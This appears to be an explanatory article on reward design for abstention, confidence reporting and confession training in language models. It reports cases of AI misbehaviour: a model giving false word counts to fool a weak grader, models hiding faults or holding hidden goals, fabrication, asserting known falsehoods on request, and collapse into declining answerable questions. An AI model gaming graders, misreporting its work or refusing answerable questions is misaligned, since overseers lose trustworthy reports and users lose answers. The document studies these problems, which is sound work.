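*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how this can happen. Suppose a model faces 1,000 questions with a threshold of 0.75, which means a penalty of 3 points. It would get 95 percent of the 500 easy questions right and 25 percent of the 500 hard ones.

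| Policy | Right | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 600 | 400 | −600 |
| Decline everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer only the easy questions | 475 | 25 | +400 |

A model scores highest by answering only the easy questions, but one that starts by answering everything can also raise its score by declining all questions more often. If the same parameters control that decision for every question, training the model to decline hard questions also makes it decline easy ones.

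Two forces should prevent this. The easy questions earn points when the model answers them, and developers usually add a "KL penalty" for moving too far from the original model. Che and colleagues write the probability of answering as σ(v), where v is an internal score. They show that both forces contain the same factor:

σ′(v) = σ(v) × (1 − σ(v))

This is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1 percent of the time, so both forces weaken as the model answers less often. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from a negative value towards zero, which makes the training curve look like progress.

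In a live test, a model with 1.5 billion parameters stopped answering, within ten training steps, questions that it could demonstrably still solve. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model eventually escaped this collapse. The experiments matter because the proofs do not cover ordinary transformers in general, where the same parameters shape both the decision to answer and the answer itself. The collapse happens only if answering every question loses points on average. *TruthRL* and *KARL* may have reached different results partly because their questions differed in difficulty for the models.

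GRPO can also change which guesses the penalty discourages. When a model almost always declines, a group of eight responses contains at most one answer. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty, so a wrong answer gets an advantage of −√7, or about −2.65, whether the penalty is 1 point or 9. A correct answer gets +2.65. Training then encourages any answer with more than a 50 percent chance of being right. With a penalty of 4.5, the model should answer only when that chance is at least 82 percent, but training would encourage a nationality guess that is right 70 percent of the time.

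### Training a confidence report

Che and colleagues recommend that the model answer every question during training and report a confidence c. The deployed system then withholds answers whose confidence is below a chosen threshold. Besides a reward for correct answers, the model receives

1 − (Y − c)²

where Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This rule gives the best average score to an honest report. If an answer has a 70 percent chance of being right, reporting 0.7 costs 0.21 points on average, while reporting 1 costs 0.30. Because the model always reports a number, it cannot collapse into silence during training. In the experiments, this method raised accuracy and calibration, and the model also answered more questions.

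A model's stated confidence tells a reader how likely the answer is to be right, but not what the answer is based on. Suppose 90 percent of the people with Italian-sounding names in the training questions speak Italian, and the model has no other information about them. Reporting 0.9 confidence that each person speaks Italian, including Ceccaldi, then earns the highest average reward. That confidence is perfectly calibrated, but a reader can't distinguish it from 0.9 for a fact that the model recalls with some doubt.

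### Training models to confess

A model could instead keep answering as before and admit its faults afterwards. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes this method, which the company tried on a version of GPT-5 Thinking:

1. The model answers, and a grader rewards the answer for correctness, helpfulness and other qualities.
2. A further message asks for a confession. The model lists the instructions and goals that the answer should have met, says whether it met them, and notes any uncertainties.
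3. A separate grader rewards the confession for honesty alone. This reward never affects the reward for the answer, so the model loses nothing by admitting a fault.

In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, including hallucination, the average probability that the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess was 4.4 percent. Read literally, this is a share of all runs, including those in which the model did nothing wrong. If the model had misbehaved in 20 percent of runs, it would have hidden or missed its fault in 22 percent of those runs.

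Most of the misses occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realise it had made a mistake. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, likewise report that models confess less reliably to genuine confusion than to intentional misbehaviour. They reason that a model that cheats on purpose can easily give evidence of it. In one experiment, a model had to write sentences of exact lengths and labelled them with false word counts to fool a weak grader. As training went on, it came to admit this almost every time.

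A cue-based guess is a much harder case because the model may have no sign that it guessed, and the grader does not see the correct answers. The grader can count the words in a sentence, but it can't easily tell whether "South Korea" was recalled or guessed from a name. A comment on the forum LessWrong, *being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, argues more generally that a report of "this is fine" is as hard to verify as the answer itself.

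Barak and colleagues also tested whether confessions help a monitor detect when a hint or bias has influenced an answer. In many cases, a monitor that read the confession did worse than one that read the model's written reasoning. This is discouraging, because a name can influence an answer much as a hint does. But the confessions covered violations of instructions, and a model can follow a hint without violating any. If the model were explicitly instructed to mark its guesses, an unmarked guess would be a violation it could confess.

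*Split Personality Training* (2026) describes a more direct approach called self-report fine-tuning. Li and colleagues used it to train models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions, and the models then also admitted to hidden goals in other tests. Training on mistakes would still not cover guesses that happened to be right.

Training for honesty may be able to prevent some fabrications. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a tool that translates a model's hidden states into sentences. In some transcripts examined with the tool, the model made something up while its hidden states apparently represented the claim as fabricated. The transcripts came mostly from an early version and had already raised concerns, so they don't show how common such cases are.

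### Results from released models

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. On the public questions of AA-Omniscience, Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score of 0.57 was slightly lower than Mythos 5's, but the difference was within the margin of error.

The net score subtracts one point per error and stayed roughly the same, so right and wrong answers increased by nearly equal amounts. The additional answers were therefore right about half the time. If some of the additional right answers came from new knowledge, the guesses among the additional answers were right less often than that. With a penalty of three points per error, Mythos 5 would clearly score higher.

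Results on other measures of honesty were mixed. In Anthropic's automated tests, Mythos 5.1 misrepresented files, tool results and earlier messages less often than previous models, and it made fewer false claims to have finished a task. But when a system prompt asked it to assert something it had identified as false, it complied more often than most recent Claude models. A model can therefore become more honest about its work while guessing more often about facts.

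A model that declines to answer when unsure also withholds some answers that would have been right. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's report on the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, gives results for facts from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language. The model was wrong on 12.1 percent of the questions and unsure on 55.2 percent. Whether this is well calibrated, as the summary claims, depends on how many of the withheld answers would have been right. If 20 percent of them would have been, withholding them prevented wrong answers to about 44 percent of all questions and right answers to about 11 percent. Whether that is better overall depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

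These comparisons are between finished models that differ in many ways, so they can't isolate the effect of any one training method.

### Guesses that are usually right

Even a perfectly applied penalty has a limited effect. The table shows the expected reward for guesses with different chances of being right, where declining to answer earns 0.

| Chance that the guess is right | Threshold 0.5 (penalty 1) | Threshold 0.75 (penalty 3) | Threshold 0.9 (penalty 9) |
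|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.4 | −1.8 | −6.0 |
| 70% | +0.4 | −0.2 | −2.0 |
| 95% | +0.9 | +0.8 | +0.5 |

A guess based on a name strongly associated with one country might well be right 95 percent of the time, and it earns a reward at all three thresholds. Raising the threshold to 0.99 would discourage such guesses, but it would also discourage the model from stating facts it recalls with 97 percent reliability. The reward depends only on whether the answer is right, so it doesn't distinguish recall from guessing when both are equally likely to be right.

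This gives good reason to expect that training preserves successful guesses, but the evidence is indirect. Che and colleagues' analysis of GRPO shows that training can encourage guesses that are much less likely to be correct than the developer intended. The results for Mythos 5.1 are consistent with a model that answers when it has about an even chance of being correct, but they do not show which of its answers were guesses.

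Other evidence suggests that training could remove even good guesses. Claude 3.5 Haiku tends to decline questions about unfamiliar names. If training strengthens that tendency, a model might decline to give Hirashima Hideyoshi's nationality even though "Japan" would probably be correct.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting responses into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" leaves out hedged answers, such as "probably Japan, going by the name". If a grader scores that answer the same as a bare "Japan", the model gets no extra reward in training for disclosing that it guessed.
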